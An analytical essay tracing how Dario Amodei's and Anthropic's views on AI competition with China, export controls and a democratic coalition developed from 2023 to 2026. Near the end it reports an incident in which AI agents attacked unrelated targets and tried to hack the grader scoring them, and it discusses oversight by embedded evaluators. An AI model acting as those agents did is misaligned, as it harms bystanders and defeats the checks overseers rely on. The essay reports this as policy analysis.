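| 4 December | Zelikow and colleagues | Yes, for defence | No | Considered, without a position | "Democratic advantage", with no stated duration |

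There is no sign of the RAND paper that Amodei credited, so the December paper is the nearest available substitute. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, and Eric Schmidt, an early investor in Anthropic, were two of its four authors. The four urged the United States to work with allies on AI, but mainly so that the coalition could discover what hostile governments might do with the technology and prepare countermeasures. They took no position on how soon AGI would arrive. They thought it was too early to rely on nuclear analogies that divided the world into haves and have-nots, and they would have let China join a wider group of suppliers if it set up an AI safety institute.

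This plan is much more cautious than Amodei's. Matheny's colleagues may have written something bolder, or Amodei may have overstated how closely RAND's paper matched his strategy.

President Biden issued his National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October, thirteen days after Amodei's essay. Amodei is unlikely to have prompted it, because Biden had commissioned it in an executive order a year earlier. Zelikow and colleagues describe the memorandum as creating a process for government agencies to evaluate serious threats from AI, with the US AI Safety Institute as a hub that could do classified work. Biden's officials treated advanced AI as a matter of national security, as Amodei did, but the evaluation process was closer to the testing he had requested in 2023 than to the entente.

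### The reasons Amodei gave

In the essay's section on politics, Amodei cited no Chinese model, intelligence finding or specific event from 2023 or 2024. He argued from general premises, such as that trade had failed to liberalise China and that AI is useful to autocrats, all of which were available to him when he testified in July 2023. The section has only two footnotes, one crediting RAND and the other about Americans' frustration with government offices.

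This matters because he did use current events when he wrote about biology. He remarked that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had "just deservedly won its creators the Nobel Prize in Chemistry". The prize committee announced the award on 9 October, two days before he published the essay. He was evidently still adding news about biology in the last days of writing, but he added none about China. If a recent Chinese advance had changed his mind, he would probably have mentioned it.

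The contrast may have an innocent explanation. Amodei trained as a biologist and followed that field closely, but he hoped experts in international relations would improve on what he had written about politics. He may have fallen back on familiar history because he was writing outside his own subject. The reasons he found easiest to explain also may not have been the ones that persuaded him.

Amodei separately explained why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of powerful AI. He thought many of the benefits would come anyway, while people could still change the risks, and he worried that a company praising its own technology would sound like a propagandist. He also disliked AI leaders who talked like prophets leading people to salvation. These reasons could explain why the offer to share benefits with other countries appeared only in an essay about benefits, even if he had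 thought of it years before. But they do not explain why he had never publicly proposed a democratic coalition or military superiority, since neither would have sounded like an advertisement.

Madhumita Murgia interviewed Amodei for the *Financial Times* that December, under a headline saying that democracies must maintain the lead in AI. The headline matches the essay's conclusion, but it contains no reason for that conclusion and no event that changed his mind. Editors usually write headlines, so the wording may not be his. He had also published his position by then, so he had a reason to defend it.

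### Borrowing, shared climate or independent agreement

Amodei could have taken the additions from what he read that summer. He and the other writers could also have picked them up in the same conversations, or each could have reached a similar plan alone from similar premises. The order of publication fits all three possibilities.

The order of publication does not establish who had an idea first. Amodei knew in October about a RAND paper that the public had not seen, so at least one plan of this kind was circulating privately. Aschenbrenner may have heard parts of it before June, perhaps even from people at Anthropic, in which case the ideas would have passed from Anthropic to him.

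There is good evidence that similar ideas were circulating at the time. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, another version of his reply to Amodei, wrote that the strategy was gaining ground among people in national security, AI safety and technology, some of whom privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". Zelikow and colleagues had discussed some of their ideas at an Aspen Strategy Group conference in July 2024, and they showed drafts to leading companies. They cited O'Keefe's article and thanked Jack Clark, presumably Anthropic's co-founder, for pointing them to the Tencent paper. Amodei thanked Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, for reviewing a draft of his essay. Many of these people were evidently in contact with one another, but the acknowledgements don't show who gave Amodei the idea of an entente.

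*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply published in July 2024, argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world it describes. On that view, each new article about a race, including Amodei's, gave others more reason to expect one.

It is also plausible that Amodei arrived at the entente by combining older ideas, without reading Aschenbrenner or O'Keefe. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage with the "decisive strategic advantage" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Controlling chips was an equally familiar idea by then, and *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (Scharre, 2024) recommended it in *Time* a month before Amodei's essay. Atoms for Peace was an obvious precedent for sharing a dangerous technology.

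A peculiar phrase or argument that Amodei shared with only one earlier writer would suggest influence, because two people seldom arrive at the same oddity by chance. "Entente" is the clearest case, and he credited RAND for it. His "eternal 1991" and his AI version of Popović have no counterpart in Aschenbrenner's chapter or O'Keefe's article.

Amodei therefore probably took the name from RAND, and he may have taken some of the plan too. His plan broadly resembles Aschenbrenner's, so Aschenbrenner may have influenced him, but the two differ enough over safety, secrecy and interference in China that Amodei probably didn't simply copy him. A dated draft of the essay, or the RAND paper with its acknowledgements, would be much better evidence of influence than the order of publication.

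## What Amodei and Anthropic did after the essay

Amodei's behaviour after October 2024 can show how firmly he held his views, though not when he first came to them. A person with a real conviction should be able to say what evidence would change it, and should stick to it when doing so is to their disadvantage. Events between January 2025 and July 2026 tested him on both.

### An article for the incoming administration

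On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei made his case in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chaired the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States if the new administration failed. They wrote that if the administration succeeded, AI could "extend American military pre-eminence".

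They were most worried about Chinese companies that used shell firms to set up datacentres in countries still able to buy advanced American chips. Under their proposal, datacentres in those countries would get the chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. The government would track exported hardware, and the largest datacentres would stay in the United States or with its closest partners.

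This made the entente's offer to other countries more concrete. In 2024 Amodei wanted to share the benefits of AI with them in return for political support. Now a country would receive chips in return for guarding them and keeping China out, a narrower deal that is easier to check.

Amodei and Pottinger also wrote that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI would probably compound. Amodei had played down such compounding in his essay three months earlier. He may have changed his mind, or the emphasis may have been Pottinger's.

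The article left out an argument Amodei had made to the Senate in 2023, for using the American lead to slow down and make AI safe. He made the argument again on a podcast within a month, so he still believed it. The article addressed an administration that had promised less regulation, so the omission is fairly good evidence that he adapted his case to his audience.

### What DeepSeek's models cost

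Later in January DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the price. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent. Brookings quoted the investor Marc Andreessen calling R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and said DeepSeek's success illustrated the limits of American chip controls.

Amodei replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the controls now mattered even more, based on three patterns in AI development.

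One was scaling, the pattern Amodei had first noticed at Baidu. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent.

Better methods and hardware make any given level of ability cheaper. Amodei and his colleagues had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year, and he now guessed the figure was about four. He argued that companies still spend as much as before, or more, on building models because more capable ones are worth so much.

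Occasionally developers also find something new to scale up. In 2024 they began to use reinforcement learning on a larger scale to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. Companies had spent so little on this kind of training that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, and several companies could get good results cheaply. Amodei expected this period to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

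He then applied these patterns to DeepSeek. He considered R1 less interesting than V3, the model it was built on, which DeepSeek had released about a month earlier. He praised V3's engineering. V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. DeepSeek said V3 cost about $6 million to train, and Amodei accepted that figure for the sake of argument.

A year of ordinary progress would have cut the cost of matching an American model to about a quarter. Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 was also weaker than those models, by a factor of about two in training cost, so he expected it to cost an eighth as much. That would be $6 million if the American model had cost $48 million. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so V3's cost was about what the trend predicted, or slightly worse.

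The factor of two is the weakest part of the calculation. If V3 was as good as the American models, the trend implied a cost of $12 million, and DeepSeek had spent half that. Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's own tests to show that Sonnet was better. But even halving the cost would have been a good year of engineering progress, far less than the hundredfold saving that had frightened investors.

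Amodei conceded that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, and he called this "geopolitically significant".

### One leading power or two

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought the large American companies had at most two or three times as many, so DeepSeek's success showed little about how a developer would fare under a severe chip shortage.

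At about $20,000 a chip, a million chips would cost $20 billion. Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, but that $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. Chip controls could therefore prevent China from building powerful AI even if they failed to stop DeepSeek.

Amodei described two possible outcomes. If China obtained millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", and both the United States and China would have powerful AI. He doubted that this would stay balanced, because China might put more talent, money and factories into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such AI. They might then use it to build better AI and make their lead last. He considered export controls the most important influence on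 which outcome occurred, because he believed that only well-enforced controls could keep millions of chips from China.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, disputes the claim that parity would favour China. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, May 2026), he points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has giant cloud-computing companies. His research also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. If he is right, two countries with equally good models might stay balanced, or the United States might pull ahead. Amodei's argument for a unipolar world would then be much less urgent, although wanting time to make AI safe could still justify a lead.

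In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the goal was to prevent military dominance and that "Everyone should be able to benefit from AI", including people in authoritarian countries. In October he had attached political conditions to sharing the benefits.

### The ChinaTalk interview

In early February Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei what people should reassess after DeepSeek. Amodei replied, "The new fact here is that there's a new competitor." Three to five American companies could already build models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too. He added that Anthropic had thought for over a year that DeepSeek was probably China's most capable developer. If so, he knew about DeepSeek when he wrote the 2024 essay, which mentions no Chinese company.

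Schneider also asked how someone who had warned about races had come to support export controls. Amodei said he had long felt it was very important to keep the United States ahead of China. He said this was "not anything new", but that he was talking about it for the first time.

It is his most direct statement that he had long held this position, and it is partly wrong. He had told the Senate in July 2023 that America must maintain its lead, and he had published the entente strategy four months before the interview. He was speaking off the cuff and may have meant only that he had never explained how the two concerns fitted together. Still, his error about his public record makes his account of his private views years earlier somewhat less reliable.

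He explained this by repeating the breathing-room argument from his 2023 Senate testimony, this time with figures. He thought opponents of AI regulation were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down alone, but that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe. His return to this argument makes it less likely that he had changed his mind about the purpose of a lead when he left it out of the 2024 essay.

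The figures match Aschenbrenner's. Both are round numbers that two people could easily choose independently, but the match slightly strengthens the case that Amodei had absorbed some of Aschenbrenner's thinking.

Schneider asked why a race to the top would not work with China. Amodei answered that one law could bind all the American companies, and that the threat of legislation made them behave better even before it passed, but that nothing comparable constrained two rival states. This supplied a step in the argument that was missing from Anthropic's founding documents. He thought treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, and favoured pursuing them for that gain.

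He named two things that would have changed his view. One was truly convincing evidence that AI threatened civilisation, which might persuade both governments to stop, though he thought the existing arguments were nowhere near strong enough. The other was a more liberal China, which he said would have made his view "completely different".

### Whether any news could count against the controls

Amodei and Pottinger had cited a Chinese chief executive's complaint about the chip embargo as evidence that the controls worked. After DeepSeek did well, Amodei concluded that the controls were more important than ever. A critic could reasonably ask what evidence would count against the policy if Chinese weakness and Chinese strength both supported it.

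The two conclusions are compatible, because a more capable rival is a better reason to want controls, and the rival's complaints may show that the controls are having some effect. But Chinese strength cannot itself be evidence that the controls work. To show that they work, Amodei needed to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and he did. He expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters. He also expected companies without enough chips to become unable to compete as reasoning models became more expensive to train.

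The forecast about chips held up, at least on the figures in Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026. The paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce computing power equal to 4 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

The expected effect on models was much harder to see. Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months", roughly the same as Amodei's estimate in January 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

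Anthropic said China had kept up because its developers were getting around the controls by smuggling chips, training models in datacentres abroad and using "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei had declined to take a position on reports of distillation in the DeepSeek essay sixteen months earlier, but distillation was now essential to his company's explanation.

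Some independent evidence supports these excuses, although a theory deserves suspicion if it gains a new one whenever a prediction fails. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei's figures imply a price of $20,000 a chip, so that sum would buy at most 125,000 chips. This is more than twice DeepSeek's reported stock but far below a million, which fits his view that only limited quantities can be smuggled.

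Renting chips is a bigger problem for Amodei because it requires no smuggling. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the rules cover chip sales, not remote use. Amodei had told Schneider that rented computing worried him less because the United States could cut it off instantly, but by May 2026 Anthropic listed it among the main loopholes to close. He or his colleagues had changed their priorities in response to evidence without changing their conclusion.

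Independent experts disagreed on how much DeepSeek's success showed about export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that the success partly reflected failures in the early controls, but that controls could still work if Washington stopped large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei from supplying a viable alternative. In a rebuttal included in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer argued that controls might change the pace of competition but could not decide who won.

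Ding goes further and calls Anthropic's position a dogma, closed to contrary evidence. He complains that the deadline for transformative AI moved from 2026–2027 in Amodei's essay to 2028 in the company's paper, and jokes that AGI is always two years away. But Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast. Ding is more persuasive about how long it takes to put a technology to use. He found in his historical research that electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, whereas Anthropic expected a government to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. If the military effects take ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may even speed that up. Amodei told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to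 15 years, so his policy depends heavily on the decisive period being short.

Anthropic did make one forecast that could prove it wrong. It said the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes. If the United States closed them and Chinese models remained only a few months behind, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But a government is unlikely to close every loophole, so Anthropic could always blame a disappointing result on poor enforcement.

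Amodei's reply to the DeepSeek panic was sound because he drew on a cost trend he had been measuring since 2020. His reply is weak evidence that he was stubborn, since anyone who accepted the trend had little reason to change course. His theory became harder to test later, when its supporters had to explain why the growing gap in chips had not produced a growing gap in models.

### Gulf money and Chinese customers

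In July 2025 *Wired* obtained a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would try to raise money in two Gulf states, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and accepted that dictators would probably profit from it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He was not thrilled, but he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

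The company had earlier declined Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar, and Kurko called the change an ethical reversal in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025). The change is evidence against the idea that Amodei refuses on principle to strengthen authoritarian governments. His admission is also more revealing than a press release because he was explaining himself to staff, some of whom he must have expected to object.

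The memo does not contradict the entente strategy. Amodei had never said that autocracies could not join, and he wanted a purely financial investment, which would give the Gulf states profits but neither chips nor models. But if a company needs an investor for its next funding round, that investor can gain influence without formal control. Amodei also justified the investment with an argument Anthropic had used since its founding, that it must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that argument can be used to excuse almost any compromise that brings in enough money.

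Six weeks later, Anthropic gave up revenue from Chinese-owned companies outside China. It already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies were still using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, Anthropic closed its services to any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China, wherever the organisation operated.

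Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or help the intelligence services. Another reason it gave, closer to its own interests, was that the companies could distill Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally" with American and allied firms.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had told the *Financial Times* the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". By early 2026 Anthropic was describing the loss as "several hundred million dollars". Both figures come from the company, and outsiders can't check them.

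Even the larger figure, $300 million a year, was small beside the company's growth. In a statement on Anthropic's website that autumn, Amodei said that annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, about $670 million a month. If the ban cost $300 million a year, Anthropic gave up about 4 per cent of its revenue, which its growth would replace in two weeks. This was a real sacrifice, and by the company's account no other frontier developer had made it, but it did not endanger the business. The Gulf investment was a harder test of the company's principles because it was potentially worth far more.

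Anthropic also benefited from the ban. Amodei cited it when he defended the company against critics in the Trump administration, and Anthropic cited it again in its dispute with the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department. Because the company keeps mentioning this sacrifice to officials, it is partly an investment in their goodwill.

The ban also fits poorly with something Amodei had told Schneider seven months earlier. He had said the world could share the benefits of AI without sharing its military power, because a company could rent its model to people in China for work on cancer drugs or energy and block questions about hydrogen bombs. He said this trade "should happen". Anthropic instead shut out Chinese-owned drug companies along with everyone else the ban covered, withholding benefits he had said everyone should have. He could answer that distillation made even harmless access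 risky, or that he had been describing a later stage when the lead was secure.

### The Senate, Nvidia and the White House

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, defended this policy before a Senate foreign relations subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control that could let China catch up. He conceded that China was ahead in much else, saying it had added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024, trained far more scientists and engineers, and had more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity.

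He said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's and that American designers had perhaps a hundred times as many chips made. Multiplied, those figures imply a 400-fold advantage in computing power. The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia that Anthropic cited five months later implies a 25-fold advantage. The two estimates cover different companies and years, but such a large difference suggests that nobody knew the size of the gap very precisely.

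Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider similar industry-wide limits on Chinese-controlled companies' access to frontier models. This would make the policy more effective, since a customer that Anthropic refuses can otherwise go to OpenAI or Google. It would also mean Anthropic was not the only company to lose the business. He praised Trump's first-term restrictions and criticised Biden's government for acting too slowly, which suited a Republican-controlled committee. But he also urged the administration not to sell China chips close in performance to Nvidia's Blackwell line, such as the H200.

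Anthropic had opposed Nvidia on this subject for months. In April, its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported Biden's "diffusion rule", which set conditions on exports of AI chips to much of the world. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smugglers hiding chips in prosthetic baby bumps (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). On 13 May the government announced that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed much of it and repeated that strict export controls were crucial.

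That November, Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei attacked a US move to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. "I think this is crazy," he said in an interview on 20 January. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported those remarks, and eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) included the rest of the comparison, in which the seller boasts that Boeing made the casings.

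The comparison is poor analysis. A nuclear weapon has one use and works on delivery, while a buyer can use AI chips for medicine or advertising and needs many thousands of them, plus skilled engineers, to build anything dangerous. The comparison is more useful as evidence that Amodei believed what he said, because he insulted both a new investor and the president's policy when he could have made the same point politely or kept quiet. Anthropic also used chips from Amazon and Google, which gave him some protection because the company depended less on Nvidia than many of its competitors did. But it is hard to see what Anthropic stood to gain from the insult.

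His relations with the Trump administration are harder to interpret. In his autumn statement he adapted his tone, stressing how much he and its officials agreed on and mentioning a good conversation with the president and a $200 million defence agreement. But he still disagreed with them about chip exports to China, writing that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips".

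The administration's harshest action against Anthropic came in March 2026, when the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei (2026) confirmed the designation in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the designation should not count as a consequence of his views on China.

### Commercial interest and open-weight models

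Amodei's campaign can be read as commercially motivated, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic for customers and often charge much less. *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, an essay written soon after R1's release, points out that Anthropic had not yet released its own reasoning model, and that Claude was among the most expensive models while DeepSeek's were among the cheapest. The essay argues that Amodei belittled R1 to prepare the market for his next product.

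The essay also misreads Amodei when it accuses him of contradicting himself by saying both that DeepSeek had smuggled chips and that export controls were working. He argued that controls could let tens of thousands of chips through and still stop millions. He also accepted DeepSeek's figure of $6 million for training V3 and did not use the alleged smuggling to dispute it.

The timing is a more serious problem for the commercial reading. Amodei asked the Senate to keep advanced chips from bad actors in July 2023. At that time he thought the United States was substantially ahead, and Anthropic had only just released its chatbot to the public. Competition from DeepSeek therefore cannot explain why he adopted this view, but it may well explain why he argued for it more often and more fiercely from 2025, when he also had good policy reasons to do so.

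In July 2026 Amodei's commercial interest finally conflicted with his stated theory. Kimi K3 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights and run it without paying the developer. Some American officials were considering restricting Chinese models of this kind. Banning American businesses from using them would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition.

Seventy-seven organisations signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, against restricting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined them after first holding back, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

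Amodei replied on 27 July, three days after the letter appeared, according to PPC Land (2026). In a statement on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His greatest fear was an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. He argued that stopping American businesses from downloading Chinese models would not address this, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. He also argued that a ban on use by legitimate American companies would do little to stop terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to be among them. He acknowledged that a ban would protect firms like his from competition, but said that this "has never been my goal".

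He would not sign the letter because he doubted its claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He thought that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to make and distribute.

He had rejected only the measure that protected Anthropic most openly and, on his own theory, did least for security. The measures he supported instead would still help the company. He wanted the government to deny China chips, stop distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. Tests could be especially hard on open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw the weights or monitor their use after release. A crackdown on distillation would hold back rivals that copied Claude.

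He had given the same reasoning in February 2025, when he told Schneider that what mattered was a model's power, and that whether its weights were available was mostly "a red herring". He kept to that view seventeen months later, when the opposite one would have suited his company better. But he spoke up only after critics had accused him of wanting a ban, and he risked very little by opposing a measure that the government had not yet adopted.

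## How Amodei restated and revised the position in 2026

Amodei published four essays on AI policy in 2026. In all of them, he maintained that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states and keep advanced chips from China. In the third, he said he had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance.

### January: limits on democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would have five worries. The newcomers might be hostile, terrorists might use them, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could be destabilising. Rivalry with autocracies, which had dominated the political part of the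 2024 essay, was now part of one of these five dangers.

Amodei kept his claims about the balance of power and about chips, which he called "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He also stated his argument about abstaining from AI development more openly than in 2024, writing that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". His objection was to China's system of government. Current Affairs quotes him calling the country "currently autocratic", and the word "currently" fits his 2025 remark to ChinaTalk that a more liberal China would have changed his view completely.

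Amodei's main addition in 2026 was a set of limits on how democracies should use AI. He argued that they should use it for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, but he found autonomous weapons harder to judge because a democracy might need them to defend itself. In 2024 he had wanted democracies to have military superiority but had said much less about what they might do with it.

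Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is evidence that Amodei meant these limits, since he would probably have given way if he cared only about American victory. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The supply-chain designation followed in March. Amodei thus lost the goodwill of the government he most wanted to see ahead of China over restrictions on its conduct.

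In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He allowed only a slight moderation, in which democracies would deny autocracies chips for a few years and spend some of the time gained on building AI more carefully. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarised his advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

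### June: a coalition with conditions

On 11 June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei set out tasks and membership conditions for the coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and together deny them to adversaries. They would agree compatible safety rules, so that a company could satisfy several regulators at once, and spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by harmonising drug approvals. They would also defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence.

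| Element | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI decides the balance of power | A lead brings military superiority | AI is likely to be the main source of military and economic power |
| 2. Abstaining hands AI to adversaries | Implied | Not argued |
| 3. Deny chips and equipment | Block or delay adversaries' access | Deny outsiders, share freely among members |
| 4. Protect model weights | Not mentioned | AI companies must meet strong security standards |
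| 5. Form a democratic coalition | Present | Present, with conditions of membership |
| 6. Seek military superiority | "Robust military superiority" | Mutual defence, and the means to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes |
| 7. Offer benefits for joining | In return for political support | In return for meeting the coalition's standards |
| 8. Aim at a lasting democratic advantage | An "eternal 1991" | Ideally the whole world joins |

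Amodei used milder language about force, but he did not lower his estimate of how much advantage a lead in AI would give. He wrote that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines.

Amodei had left open in 2024 whether a friendly autocracy could join, and his conditions for membership partly answer that question. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposed for the United States. He wanted to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance. He also wanted anyone facing legal action by the government to have access to AI as capable as the government's. An autocracy that accepted such rules could join without holding elections.

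The United States did not meet this standard itself. Amodei wrote that current law still allowed the bulk purchases, and the other safeguards were only his proposals. His plan therefore depended on the coalition's most powerful member passing laws its government had shown little interest in.

Amodei also promised that each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This is closer to Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference than to the AI political organisers of the 2024 essay, but it applies only to members. Amodei still wanted to contain regimes that stayed outside.

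The offer to share AI soon ran into a practical problem. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June, a day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. O'Keefe had worried in 2024 that a country might take its share of the benefits and then leave. Prospective members now also had reason to worry that Washington might withdraw the benefits once they depended on them.

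Amodei thanked Jason Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for commenting on drafts. Both had helped write the cautious December 2024 paper on defending against hostile governments' AI. The acknowledgment shows that he was exchanging ideas with people in that circle by 2026, but not where he got the entente idea two years earlier.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called the June plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The description fits the plan's supply chains and mutual defence, but fits its conditions on members less well, since the United States accepted many repressive governments as allies during the Cold War.

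### September: a declared change of mind

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that over the previous few months he had become convinced that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Under this approach, which he called "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

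He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this feedback, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored their performance, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He warned other companies against treating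 the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

This looks like a genuine update. Amodei named two recent facts that had prompted it. He had already written in January that much more significant action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", and the incident was evidence of that kind.

The feedback loop was less of a surprise, since Amodei had written in January that it was already under way and might be one or two years from the point where AI built the next generation on its own. He changed his position on slowing down because a danger he had forecast arrived sooner than expected and became easier to see. His underlying view of AI changed much less than his recommendation.

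Amodei was also under outside pressure. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, describes how Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly on 8 September. In a post that drew more than 170 million views, Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Amodei published his essay four days later. The resignation may have affected when he published or how strongly he wrote, but he could point to better reasons for changing his position.

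His plan has three steps, which he thought need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as the evaluator METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without such access, nobody outside could tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so.
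2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of the most useful agreements would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

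Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. That commitment makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow AI development. The limits on speed depend on companies and governments that Amodei does not control.

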